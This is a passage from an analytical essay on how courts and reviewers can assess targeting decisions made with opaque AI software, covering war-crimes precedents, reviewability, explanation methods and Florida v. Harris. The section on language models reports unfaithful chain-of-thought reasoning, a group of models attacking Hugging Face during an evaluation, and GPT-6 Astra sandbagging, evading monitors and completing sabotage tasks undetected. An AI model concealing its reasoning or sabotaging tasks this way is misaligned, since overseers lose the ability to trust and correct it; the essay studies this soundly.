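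If this ruling stood alone, commanders would benefit from knowing little. But the tribunal also ruled that a commanding general who receives inadequate reports must demand better ones, and cannot use his failure to do so as a defence. It held another defendant, Wilhelm List, responsible for thousands of unlawful reprisal killings, which he had failed to stop although his headquarters had received reports of them. These rulings concerned generals who governed occupied territory, so they apply to officers approving strikes only by analogy. But a score of 85 with no supporting evidence resembles an inadequate report, so an officer who has time to ask for more and doesn't has a weak defence.

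Rendulic probably did not deserve the benefit of the rule. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) summarises a book by historians, lawyers and ethicists, who concluded that he never thought it necessary to destroy the whole region. He and his senior officers saw this as a distraction from the retreat until Hitler ordered it. Hitler did so at the urging of the Nazi commissioner for Norway, whose motives were largely political. The prosecutors never asked Rendulic why the destruction did not vary with the threat from place to place, and the judges seem to have taken his account at face value.

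The rule has nevertheless become firmly established. It requires the commander's mistake to be objectively reasonable as well as honest, and a mistake that results from failing to check the available information is not reasonable.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set out the objective part in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the trial of the man who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years. An attack is disproportionate if a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who used the information at hand sensibly, could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties. The judges used a similar test for distinction, under which nobody may attack a person if it is not reasonable, given the circumstances and the information available, to believe that he is a combatant.

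The number of deaths can still be evidence. Suppose software reports that a house is empty, and the strike kills eight people. If the tool had been reliable and nothing suggested that anyone was inside, the commander may have done nothing wrong. But if the commander had reports showing that it had missed residents in three of the last ten strikes, he should not have trusted it.

How much information counts as reasonably available depends on the situation. Gillard (2018), in a paper for the think tank Chatham House, contrasts deliberate targeting, where staff can assess the expected harm carefully, with decisions in the heat of battle. Software blurs this contrast because a system may hold a great deal of information that its users cannot reach in practice. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide and must answer for recommendations that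 he neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit. A warning three menus away was hardly available to him in that time. A fair review would probably have to examine not only his decision but also those of the screen's designer, who had access to the warning, and the senior officer who chose the pace.

States also disagree about how demanding the standard is. The US military's Law of War Manual, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, allows attacks despite some doubt if commanders decide in good faith on the information available at the time and take feasible precautions to verify the target. According to a second Lieber Institute commentary, the manual still omits the word "reasonably" before "available". The omission could help an officer who sincerely trusted a bad tool and never asked about it, though less than the wording suggests, because he also had a duty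 to verify the target.

### Why courts ask for reasons

A reviewer deciding whether a belief was honest has to find out what the belief was, and the obvious way is to ask for reasons. This is routine outside war. The Lieber Institute article on black-box targeting points out that police officers must justify arrests, agencies must justify regulations, and judges write opinions to explain their rulings.

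The best-known American case on what it means to review a decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), which concerned shares in a utility company. The company's managers had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, was considering plans to reorganise it. Under the plan the managers had proposed, these shares would have given them more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud but required the managers to give up the shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest, saying it was applying principles that courts had developed for trustees and others in positions of trust.

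The Supreme Court held that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The SEC also argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule for managers. The Court accepted that the SEC could have adopted such a rule. But the SEC had not relied on that experience when it made the order, so the Court refused to uphold the order on that ground and sent the case back.

The Court gave two explanations for this. Judges cannot review a decision unless they know the considerations behind it. And Congress had entrusted the policy judgement to the SEC, so judges who supplied a better reason would be making the decision themselves. Justice Black, who dissented with two colleagues, thought the SEC's grounds were clear enough. He observed that the agency could now simply reword its opinion, and warned that courts could slow agencies down by demanding ever more detailed findings.

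Even in peacetime, the principle applies only in some settings. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds legislation on grounds that Congress never stated. Appeal courts may also uphold a lower court's judgment even if that court's reasons were wrong. In English administrative law, according to Cobbe and colleagues, officials have no general duty to give reasons.

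The Chenery rule does not transfer directly to war. The Court could review the SEC's order because Congress had provided for such review, whereas courts do not routinely review individual attacks. A court can also send an order back to an agency for better reasons, but it cannot undo an attack. Nor does the test in Galić depend only on an officer's stated reasons. Suppose an officer writes that he attacked a bridge for its symbolic value, when the file he had showed tanks about to cross it. Under Chenery, a court would set the order aside because of the bad reason. A reviewer applying the law on attacks would probably still find that the bridge was a military objective, though the officer's note would raise doubts about how he had weighed the risk to civilians.

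The suspicion of reasons invented afterwards does apply to decisions to use force. Rendulic probably invented his plea of necessity afterwards, and a record of his thinking from October 1944 might have exposed this. Chenery also suits software settings much better than it suits single attacks. A general who sets a casualty allowance usually has a staff, a lawyer and some time to write down the reasons, and a superior can send the decision back before anyone attacks under it.

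### Justifying reasons and causal explanations

A reviewer who asks why an attack happened may be given a justifying reason or a causal explanation. A justifying reason is offered to show that the decision was lawful or right. A causal explanation describes what produced the decision or the output, whether or not that justifies it. In a hypothetical case, an army bombs a workshop, killing two fighters and a neighbour, and an investigator receives two accounts of the strike.

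The officer who approved the attack on the workshop gives his reasons. Drone footage from three nights showed men carrying mortar tubes into the building, and someone had been firing mortars at a nearby base from the same street. He expected the attack to stop the firing for several days. He knew that a couple lived next door, chose a small bomb to protect them, and judged that the remaining risk was not excessive.

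The software's log shows that the workshop scored 0.87, above the threshold of 0.80. The inputs were 14 vehicle visits after dark in one week, three phones linked to suspects, and the workshop's location 600 metres from an earlier launch site. When an engineer reruns the program without the phone data, the score falls to 0.74.

The investigator can use the officer's statement to work out whether the attack would be lawful if the facts were as he describes them. She can watch the footage, ask whether the expected advantage was realistic, and consider whether the risk to the couple was excessive. The log doesn't help with that last question, because it contains nothing about the couple or the value of stopping the mortars.

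The log does let her find out why the workshop came to the officer's attention and whether the software was running with the approved threshold. It also shows that the workshop would not have been on the list without the phones. This matters if she learns that the owner repairs phones, because the software may have flagged him because of his customers and may be flagging every phone repairer in the city. She could not have learned this from the officer's statement, since he may not know how the software produced the score.

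She still doesn't know whether he acted on the grounds he gives. He may have approved the strike because the score was high and only looked at the footage the next morning. If the log shows that he first opened the footage after the strike, the reasons in his statement could have justified the attack, but they were not his reasons for approving it.

People's decisions have causal explanations too. Someone's exhaustion and a general's demand for ten targets by midnight may fully explain why that person approved a target, without justifying the approval. But if image-recognition software flags a building because it has detected a mortar tube, and the tube is really there, the cause of the output is also a good reason to consider an attack.

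### Reviewability

Both accounts of the workshop strike leave out earlier decisions. People chose phone links as an input, set the threshold at 0.80, and decided whether to test the software on ordinary businesses. Cobbe and colleagues introduced the concept of reviewability to cover such decisions. A process is reviewable if the people responsible for it keep the records that others need to assess it. Reviewability is a property of the whole process, including what people do, and not just of the model.

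*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) divides automated decision-making into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. For targeting software, commissioning would include the army's reasons for buying it and its contract with the supplier. Model building would include the choice and labelling of the training data. Decision-making would cover each use of the software and its consequences, and investigation would cover audits and the disclosure of records. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI in targeting should be treated as part of a larger system of people and technology, not as a separate source of error.

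Cobbe and colleagues base the idea on English administrative law, in which judges mostly ask whether an official reached a decision properly, not whether the decision was right. The official may take advice but may not hand the decision over entirely, and must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can often check this without understanding how a model works internally. The investigator in the workshop case could look at the inputs the designers chose, the training data, the score and what the officer did with it. She could discover that nobody had thought about phone repairers, even if she couldn't interpret any of the numbers in the model.

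Cobbe and colleagues want information that is relevant to the particular reviewer, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, so an army need not record everything. They also identify "unwitting" opacity, in which people fail to record something because it doesn't occur to them that anyone will need it. This can happen without any secrecy or difficult mathematics. If nobody wrote down why the threshold was 0.80, even a perfect explanation of the model would not give a reviewer the reason.

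English judges can usually stop once they have found the process sound, but that is not enough for attacks, because the proportionality rule also concerns the substance of the decision. Officers could follow every step correctly and still approve an attack that any reasonable commander would have expected to cause excessive harm. Records can make an attack reviewable, but someone with authority still has to examine them.

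## Why a system's reasons may be impossible to state

In the workshop case, an engineer could rerun the program without three phones, so the investigator learned that those phones had pushed the score over the threshold. If she asked why the model treated them as a sign of an enemy position, the engineer might have no answer, even with access to every file.

The American scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016, and writers on military software have adopted her distinction. The first is secrecy, since armies classify their targeting software and companies protect their code. The second is lack of expertise, because most judges and commanders couldn't read a program even if they had access to it. The third is a mismatch between how a learned model calculates and how people reason.

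Suppose a court obtains the code, the training data and all the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and appoints an excellent engineer to study them. This removes the secrecy (the outer part of the "double black box") and makes up for the judges' lack of expertise. The engineer can repeat the calculation and get the same score of 0.87, but may still be unable to give a reason for it that the court could assess. Full disclosure to an expert therefore doesn't remove the mismatch between the model's calculation and human reasoning. According to the Lieber Institute article on black-box targeting, military systems will probably have all three kinds of opacity, and the mismatch is the hardest to deal with.

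*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system can be opaque in practice because an expert who could follow any single step lacks the time to follow billions, or because an army retrains the model every few weeks and may replace it before anyone finishes examining it. A system is opaque in principle if nobody is in a position to understand it, for instance because people can't connect its inner layers to anything meaningful. Wood and Rebera think virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. "In principle" may be too strong, since they also apply it to cases where the relevant mathematics is not known yet.

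### From an image to a score

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 of them, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. A unit in the first layer takes a few of these numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. If the inputs are 0.8 and 0.3 and the weights are 1.5 and −2, the sum is 0.6. The unit typically passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Thousands of other units do the same with other weights, the next layer repeats the process with their results, and a last step converts the final sum into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.91 can be read as a 91 per cent probability only if developers have checked the scores against real outcomes.

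A person's data, such as the number of calls to a suspect, goes through the same arithmetic.

Training repeatedly shifts each weight slightly to bring the scores closer to the labels, and nothing in this process makes any unit stand for "weapon". One unit may respond to dark diagonal lines, which rifles, brooms and shadows all produce, and it may affect the score only in combination with hundreds of others. If most of the pictures labelled "fighter" show rifles, the model will probably come to respond to rifles, but also to the dusty roads in those pictures. So an engineer who reads all the weights will not find "because he carried a weapon" among them. The engineer has to infer what the model responds to, and researchers have developed several methods for doing so.

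### Highlighting the influential parts

The simplest methods colour the parts of an image that most influenced the score, producing a saliency map. One version calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another, GradCAM, does a similar calculation at a late layer of the network and produces a blurrier patch. A reviewer can use the map to decide where to look. If the software labels a lorry a missile launcher and the map highlights the edge of the road, she has good reason to distrust the label.

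A saliency map may have little to do with the model it is meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what the networks had learned. The maps from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, did not change. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), other researchers applied the test to software that draws boxes around objects, and at least one combination of detector and method failed.

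Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the model. GradCAM passed, but in a study of images taken from above, it marked only one of the five aeroplanes in a scene (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*). GradCAM averages influence over the whole image, so one object can obscure the others, and a reviewer might wrongly conclude that the other four aircraft had not influenced the result. Even an accurate map shows where the influence came from, but not what the model detected there. If the map highlights a man's hands, a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the model detected a rifle or a shovel.

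### Changing the input

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Engineers find one by editing the input and rerunning the model, or by searching for the smallest edit that lowers the score below the threshold.

In an invented example, a model scores a walled compound at 0.91, above the 0.80 threshold for the target list. An engineer removes the parked vehicles from the image, and the score falls to 0.42. The reviewer knows that, with everything else unchanged, the compound would not have been on the list without the vehicles. She can check whether they were still there on the day of the attack, and whether the model gives similar scores to other yards with many parked vehicles.

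The experiment shows that the score depends on the vehicles, but not that they were a lawful ground for attack. The legal question is what they were doing there. A wedding also fills a yard with vehicles, and the score might have fallen just as far if they had been ambulances.

Even the figure of 0.42 should be interpreted with care. Klotz and colleagues took an image that a model had classified as farmland with a score of 0.90 and covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle. The score rose to 0.99, although hiding farmland should have lowered it. With most of the picture blacked out, the score was still 0.38. Models behave unpredictably on images unlike those in their training data, and few aerial photographs contain large black rectangles. If the engineer blacked out the vehicles, the black patches themselves could account for some of the fall from 0.91. He should replace the vehicles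 with realistic ground instead, try several versions and see whether the result holds.

### Sharing out the score

Removing the vehicles can also give them too much credit. Suppose the compound has a radio mast too, and the engineer tries every combination:

| Left in the image | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Vehicles only | 0.35 |
| Mast only | 0.42 |
| Vehicles and mast | 0.91 |

The vehicles add 0.23 when there is no mast and 0.49 when there is one. SHAP, probably the most widely used method of this kind, takes the average, 0.36. The same calculation gives 0.43 for the mast, and the two averages add up to the whole rise from 0.12 to 0.91. The formula comes from the Shapley value in game theory, which divides a team's earnings among its members by averaging what each adds over all the orders in which they could have joined. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations,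 so programs often estimate the result from a sample of them.

Calculating how much each part of an image contributes to a model's score can reveal a fault that accuracy tests miss. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used Shapley values to do this for eight models that recognise military vehicles in radar images. The images came from MSTAR, a standard American dataset from the 1990s with ten classes of target. The models identified 93 to 98 per cent of the test images correctly, but the ground around the vehicle accounted for 27 to 50 per cent of the contributions to the score, and the most accurate model relied on it most.

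The scenes were all flat grassland, and conditions such as the height and dampness of the vegetation differed between vehicle classes when the images were collected. The test images came from similar scenes, so relying on the grass did little harm to the models' performance, but it might do a great deal in a town. A commander who knew only the 98 per cent figure would have had no warning of this.

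SHAP's rankings can be unreliable when inputs rise and fall together, as phone contacts with a suspect and visits to his house would. A model can use either, and chance during training may decide which. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, surveyed 77 public datasets and found that in 68 per cent of them, retraining the same type of model from a different random starting point could change which input ranked higher. They also prove that no ranking of such inputs can accurately reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties at once. Their remedy is to average over many models and report ties. This instability matters less in reviewing a single past attack, because the reviewer wants to know about the model the army used. It matters more if an army claims that its software "mainly looks at" one kind of evidence, since the claim may be false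 after the next update.

A SHAP score can mislead even about a single fixed model. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which an input that matters to the prediction receives a score of zero while other inputs score higher. The examples are constructed, so they show that this can happen but not how often. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a corrected calculation and advises against using the existing one where explanations must be rigorous, which presumably includes decisions to use lethal force.

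### Reading the inside of the model

Some researchers try to interpret how a network turns an input into a score. They record the activity of the network's units, train a second model to break that activity down into "features", and look at which inputs activate each feature. Then they switch a feature off and see whether the output changes. If a feature that responds to weapons was active when the software scored a man, and switching it off lowered his score, a reviewer would have something close to a reason for the score, namely that he carried a weapon.

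A feature's name is still somebody's interpretation of the examples that activate it, and a feature can be active without affecting the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 sentences to test how well SHAP could identify the features that affected a language model's output. Scores calculated for each sentence did better than averages over many sentences on the study's measure of faithfulness, at 0.41 against −0.27 in one set-up, but this advantage came from separating active features from inactive ones. Among active features alone, the averages did slightly better, though the scores for individual sentences were still better at showing whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The method therefore works in part, but a court could hardly rely on it yet to establish why an army bombed a house.

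### Language models that explain themselves

Unlike these methods, a large language model can explain its recommendations in fluent prose. But it generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, with no guarantee that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the recommendation. So-called reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model computes its answer partly from those steps, but they can still leave out something that changed the answer.

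In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the amount of detail in an explanation does not show that it is complete.

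Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the wrong answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70 per cent of these, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent depending on the model.

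These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure. He suggests the difference arose because his hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and because the model may have changed. When he classified the same cases a second way, the overall rate rose from 70 to 83 per cent. He did not check either classification against human judgements.

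How often models mentioned a hint depended on the type of hint. They mentioned a supposedly stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time, the professor's opinion 54 per cent and their own supposed earlier answer 36 per cent. The last two resemble the senior people's opinions and earlier recommendations that fill a military headquarters. If a planning model is told that the general already favours a target, its reasoning may well omit that preference.

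Young also used a cruder keyword search to compare the chain of thought with the final answer shown to the user. The search found hints in about 87.5 per cent of the chains but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An army that stored only the final answers would lose most of this evidence.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions, without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model answers yes to two contradictory questions and gives a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

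A system's recorded reasoning can be valuable even when it is incomplete. A policy expert told Kahn (2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*) that after a group of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, the chains of thought were among the few means investigators had of working out what had happened. The words "the general wants this one" in a log would be strong evidence of what influenced a recommendation, but the general may have influenced it even if the log contains no such words.

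This kind of evidence may be getting scarcer. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying technical document, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When told to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stressed that most of these findings came from tests in which it had instructed the model to avoid detection, and it found no sign that the model was hiding encoded reasoning in ordinary text.

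Astra also uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning without words. The model passes its internal numbers through the same block of layers several times without writing anything between passes. Kahn reports that this can greatly reduce computing costs, which gives other companies a reason to copy it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible, and that he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the design. It is therefore unclear how much of the decrease in monitorability comes from recurrent depth.

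### A generated justification as evidence

Suppose a language model recommends attacking the compound and attaches a paragraph on why the attack would be lawful. According to the paragraph, the vehicles belong to an enemy unit, the mast relays its orders and no civilians live nearby. Maven, the US military's targeting system, reportedly drafts such justifications.

The paragraph can be useful as an argument. A legal adviser can check each claim against the footage and the intelligence, and if the claims are true and sufficient, it doesn't matter who or what wrote them. They might include a point that a tired officer had missed.

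When a model writes a paragraph explaining why the software recommended attacking a compound, that paragraph is weak evidence of the actual reason, since the recommendation may have depended on something the paragraph leaves out. It is no evidence of what the commander believed unless he read and accepted it before the attack. A Lieber Institute article points out that the legality of an action in war often depends on whether the explanation offered for it is true. A reviewer should therefore disregard how well the paragraph is written. She could ask the same model to argue from the same file that the compound is civilian. If the second paragraph is as convincing as the first, the decision has to rest on the underlying evidence.

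Routinely using language models to write the reasons for a decision would also remove a modest safeguard. An officer who writes his own reasons sometimes notices that he has none. He may not notice if a language model writes them, because it can nearly always produce a paragraph.

### Could simpler models do the job?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should avoid much of this trouble by starting with models that people can read, at least for high-stakes decisions. She reasoned that any explanation simpler than an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. She also rejected the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, especially when the inputs are already meaningful, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. Wood and Rebera also accept that some small learned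 models can be transparent.

In image recognition, a single pixel means nothing by itself, and nobody can write a short list of rules about pixels that picks out a lorry from above. Engineers working on radar images used to combine edge detection with handcrafted rules. Neural networks were more accurate and efficient, according to *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025). Some of that advantage may be illusory, since Li and colleagues showed how much the networks relied on the grass in the images. A fair comparison would test both approaches on new terrain.

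Researchers have also built image classifiers that are easier to interpret. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one that links its output to particular patches of the image. The maps showing these patches did change when the researchers randomised the model's weights. But a reviewer who knows which patch mattered still doesn't know what the model responded to within it.

With images, though, people can often check the output without understanding the model. Wood and Rebera imagine software that flags an unarmed man as a threat. The operator looks at the video, sees that he is unarmed and does nothing. The model's opacity does little harm in this case, provided the operator has time to look and the weapon doesn't fire by itself.

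A picture can't show that a man belongs to an armed group, so software that judges this has to combine phone contacts, movements and other records, which is known as data fusion. Rudin's argument is much stronger here because a person can understand most of the inputs. A simple points system could have produced the workshop's score. It might give two points for each phone linked to a suspect, one for every five night-time visits and three for a launch site within a kilometre, and flag any site that reaches ten. The workshop would get 11 points, six of them for phones. Before any attack, anyone reading the rules could have asked how they would score phone repairers.

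A points system has limits. If image-recognition software counts the visits, its errors go into the total. An enemy who learned the rules could avoid being flagged, and the rules would become unreadable with thousands of inputs. An opaque model might also find real patterns that no points system captures. But an army that wants to use such a model for data fusion should first have to show, on recent data from the same conflict, that it makes clearly fewer mistakes than the best readable alternative.

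## Does a decision without stated reasons escape review?

If nobody can say why a model scored a compound at 0.91, an officer who bombed it because of the score may seem unable to justify the attack. Some writers conclude that opaque software puts such decisions beyond review. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attack is lawful only if the person who decided on it had reasonable grounds to believe that the target was lawful and that the expected civilian harm was not excessive.
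2. A reviewer can test those grounds only if somebody can state them.
3. Someone who relied on an opaque output cannot state them.
4. So nobody can review the decision.

Few people dispute the first premise, which restates the reasonable commander standard. The disagreement is about the other two premises and whether the conclusion follows.

In a Lieber Institute article on black-box targeting, Scott Sullivan goes through the rules on attack one at a time and comes close to arguing that a decision without stated reasons escapes review. A US naval handbook says that international law doesn't define direct participation in hostilities, so combatants must make an honest determination from all the relevant facts available. Sullivan thinks this is difficult for a commander who doesn't know what facts the software's output is based on. Commanders will also struggle to verify a target if they don't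 know what information led the software to flag it. If software weighs civilian harm against military advantage, they may lose control of that judgement without realising it. But Sullivan says that checking such an assessment is "only marginally easier after-the-fact" than in real time, so he doesn't go as far as calling review impossible.

The Responsible Statecraft opinion article *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that commanders, lawyers and courts cannot know the basis of an algorithmic targeting decision, and that the law of war cannot be enforced unless someone can state that basis. Yet it also calls on armies to disclose their algorithms to reviewers after a strike and to give independent investigators binding access. These measures would achieve little if the basis were unknowable, so the article seems to assume that reviewers could learn something useful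 from them.

### Proven reliability instead of reasons

People often act reasonably on sources that give no reasons. A doctor may prescribe a drug because of a blood test whose chemistry she can't explain, provided she knows how often the test is wrong. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), with an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan, the US Supreme Court considered such a source, a police dog called Aldo.

Police in Florida stopped Clayton Harris for an expired licence plate, and a police dog named Aldo signalled drugs at the driver's door. According to Midpage's summary of *Florida v. Harris*, the officer found ingredients for making methamphetamine but no drugs. At a second stop Aldo signalled again, and the officer found nothing. Florida's supreme court held that the first search lacked a proper basis because the state had not produced records of the dog's performance in the field. The court also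 noted that Florida had no standard training or certification for such dogs, as Courthouse News reported.

The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision, holding that a dog's satisfactory performance in a certification or training programme can be enough to justify a search. *SCOTUS*, an article in the ABA Journal, reports that Aldo had completed a 120-hour course in detecting narcotics and a 40-hour refresher, and that his handler had also received training. Neither of Aldo's two alerts had led the officer to drugs, but the Court held that this did not outweigh the evidence from training and testing.

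According to the State of Tennessee's summary of *Florida v. Harris*, the judges considered controlled tests of drug-detection dogs more informative than field records because the trainers know where the drugs are. In the field, police rarely search a car if the dog shows no interest, so they don't find out what it missed. A dog that signals at an empty car may also have smelled drugs that were there earlier, but the records would count this as a mistake.

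The case of Aldo, a police dog, shows that a reviewer does not always need the grounds behind each output. Nobody could ask Aldo what he had smelled, but the judges could still decide whether the officer had been right to rely on him. An army could similarly show a reviewer how well its software had recognised rocket launchers in tests, even if nobody could explain any single result.

One difference between targeting and Aldo's work is that conditions change more in targeting. Kagan accepted that a dog's signal may count for less if the dog and its handler were working in unfamiliar conditions, which are common in war. Smoke and rubble change what a camera records, and displaced families change their movements and phone use. The enemy also adapts. A militia can quickly move its launchers into ordinary lorries, whereas drug smugglers can't easily change how cocaine smells.

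Targets may also be much rarer in the field than in the tests. Suppose testers show the software 100 launchers and 100 civilian lorries, and it flags 90 of the launchers and five of the lorries, so about 95 per cent of the flagged vehicles are launchers. The army then uses it in a district with ten launchers and 2,000 lorries. At the same error rates, it will flag nine launchers and 100 lorries, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged vehicles will be launchers. An officer who relied on the certificate alone to treat a flagged vehicle as a launcher would usually be wrong, even though the certificate was accurate.

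Harris also had a hearing, where his lawyer could question the officer and dispute the quality of the training. According to SCOTUSblog's page on *Florida v. Harris*, the training evidence is sufficient "subject to challenge by the defendant". A man on a target list usually doesn't know he is on it, and nobody represents him. An army could appoint an officer to argue against each proposed target, but that officer would work for the same commander as the people who proposed it.

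Finally, a mistaken search is far less serious than a mistaken killing. The police needed only a "fair probability" to search, according to Congressional Digest's summary of *Florida v. Harris*. By searching, the officer also finds out whether the dog was right, while an air strike may destroy the evidence that would have shown the mistake. So the ruling is a better precedent for using a score to decide where to send a drone for a closer look. A good test record may well be enough for that purpose.

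### When "a tested system flagged it" is a good reason

An officer who relied on an opaque system can still give a reason for his decision by saying that a tested system flagged the target. A reviewer can check whether that is true and whether it justified the decision.

A commander can sometimes justify an automated use of force without explaining each shot. For example, a warship's automatic gun shoots down missiles, and hardly anything civilian moves like a missile. The captain can justify having switched the gun on by pointing to its tests and to the empty sea around the ship.

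For an attack on a lorry in a town, the same sentence would be nearly worthless without more facts. The officer would need to know how often the software had wrongly flagged civilian lorries in similar places, and whether anyone had retrained the model or moved the threshold since the test. He would also need to know roughly how many launchers and lorries were in the district because, as the example above shows, he can't turn an error rate into a probability without those numbers. And he should know what the software leaves out, such as people standing nearby.

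The commander would also need other evidence if there was time to get it, and that evidence should be independent of the software's inputs. If the software flagged a man because of his phone contacts, an analyst who looks at the same contacts and agrees adds very little, but drone footage of the man carrying a launcher would add a lot.

An officer doesn't have to collect all these facts himself, since the testers could summarise them on a page. But *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, points to a lack of clear guidelines on how well commanders must understand the systems they use.

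A test record can justify relying on software only where testers can find out the right answers. They can inspect a lorry to check whether the software identified it correctly. But they often can't establish whether a man belonged to an armed group, so a test may only compare the software's guesses with those of analysts. Testers can compare a casualty estimate with the number of people who died, if anyone counts them, but they have no correct answer for whether 12 expected deaths would be excessive. They could ask experienced commanders, but that would measure only how often the software's answers matched theirs. So a tested system's output may help justify an identification, but it can't justify the judgement that the harm is acceptable. If the officer makes that judgement himself, he should be able to explain it.

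### Human judgement is opaque too

Another objection is that reviewers already accept decisions from people whose reasoning nobody can inspect. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, a paper by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, suggests that critics hold software to an unrealistic standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be.

In experiments by the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. An officer who explains why he approved a strike may likewise be sincere but mistaken about his reasons.

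Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations are often irrelevant to soldiers using a weapon. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and their users mainly need to predict what the weapons will do. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody will read an explanation. If someone is supervising it, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a long one takes too long to read in combat. Wood also worries that armies will treat explainability as a formality and neglect training.

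Wood compares opaque systems to the dogs that armies use in combat, which are also opaque but usually predictable to a handler who knows them. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, including one that means Buddy knows there is food nearby, which might be poisonous. He can't fully explain how he tells them apart. An animal psychologist might understand dogs better in general but would be worse at predicting Buddy. Wood thinks soldiers should get to know a particular system in the same way, by training with it.

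As an example of what can otherwise go wrong, he cites the US cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. He attributes this to the crew's overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad coordination between units. He argues that an explanation of the software would not have dealt with any of these problems.

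This is a strong argument about what soldiers need during an attack, but it is weaker for review, most of which happens before or afterwards. Wood accepts that explanations are valuable at those stages, because they help engineers find out why a system did something unwanted. He also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their software to avoid false alarms, even if it then misses more targets. A reviewer can't assume this, because checking it is part of her job. Intelligence officers say that Israel's army lowered Lavender's threshold when it ran short of targets.

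In their July 2026 paper, Wood and Rebera are more cautious about deploying opaque systems. They hold that a commander should avoid them by default, and should never use one without a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it may make. Their main exception is for overload, because they treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. Suppose a commander can handle the current threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If her staff and simpler systems can't relieve her, she may hand a narrow task to an opaque system, such as launching interceptors at incoming missiles.

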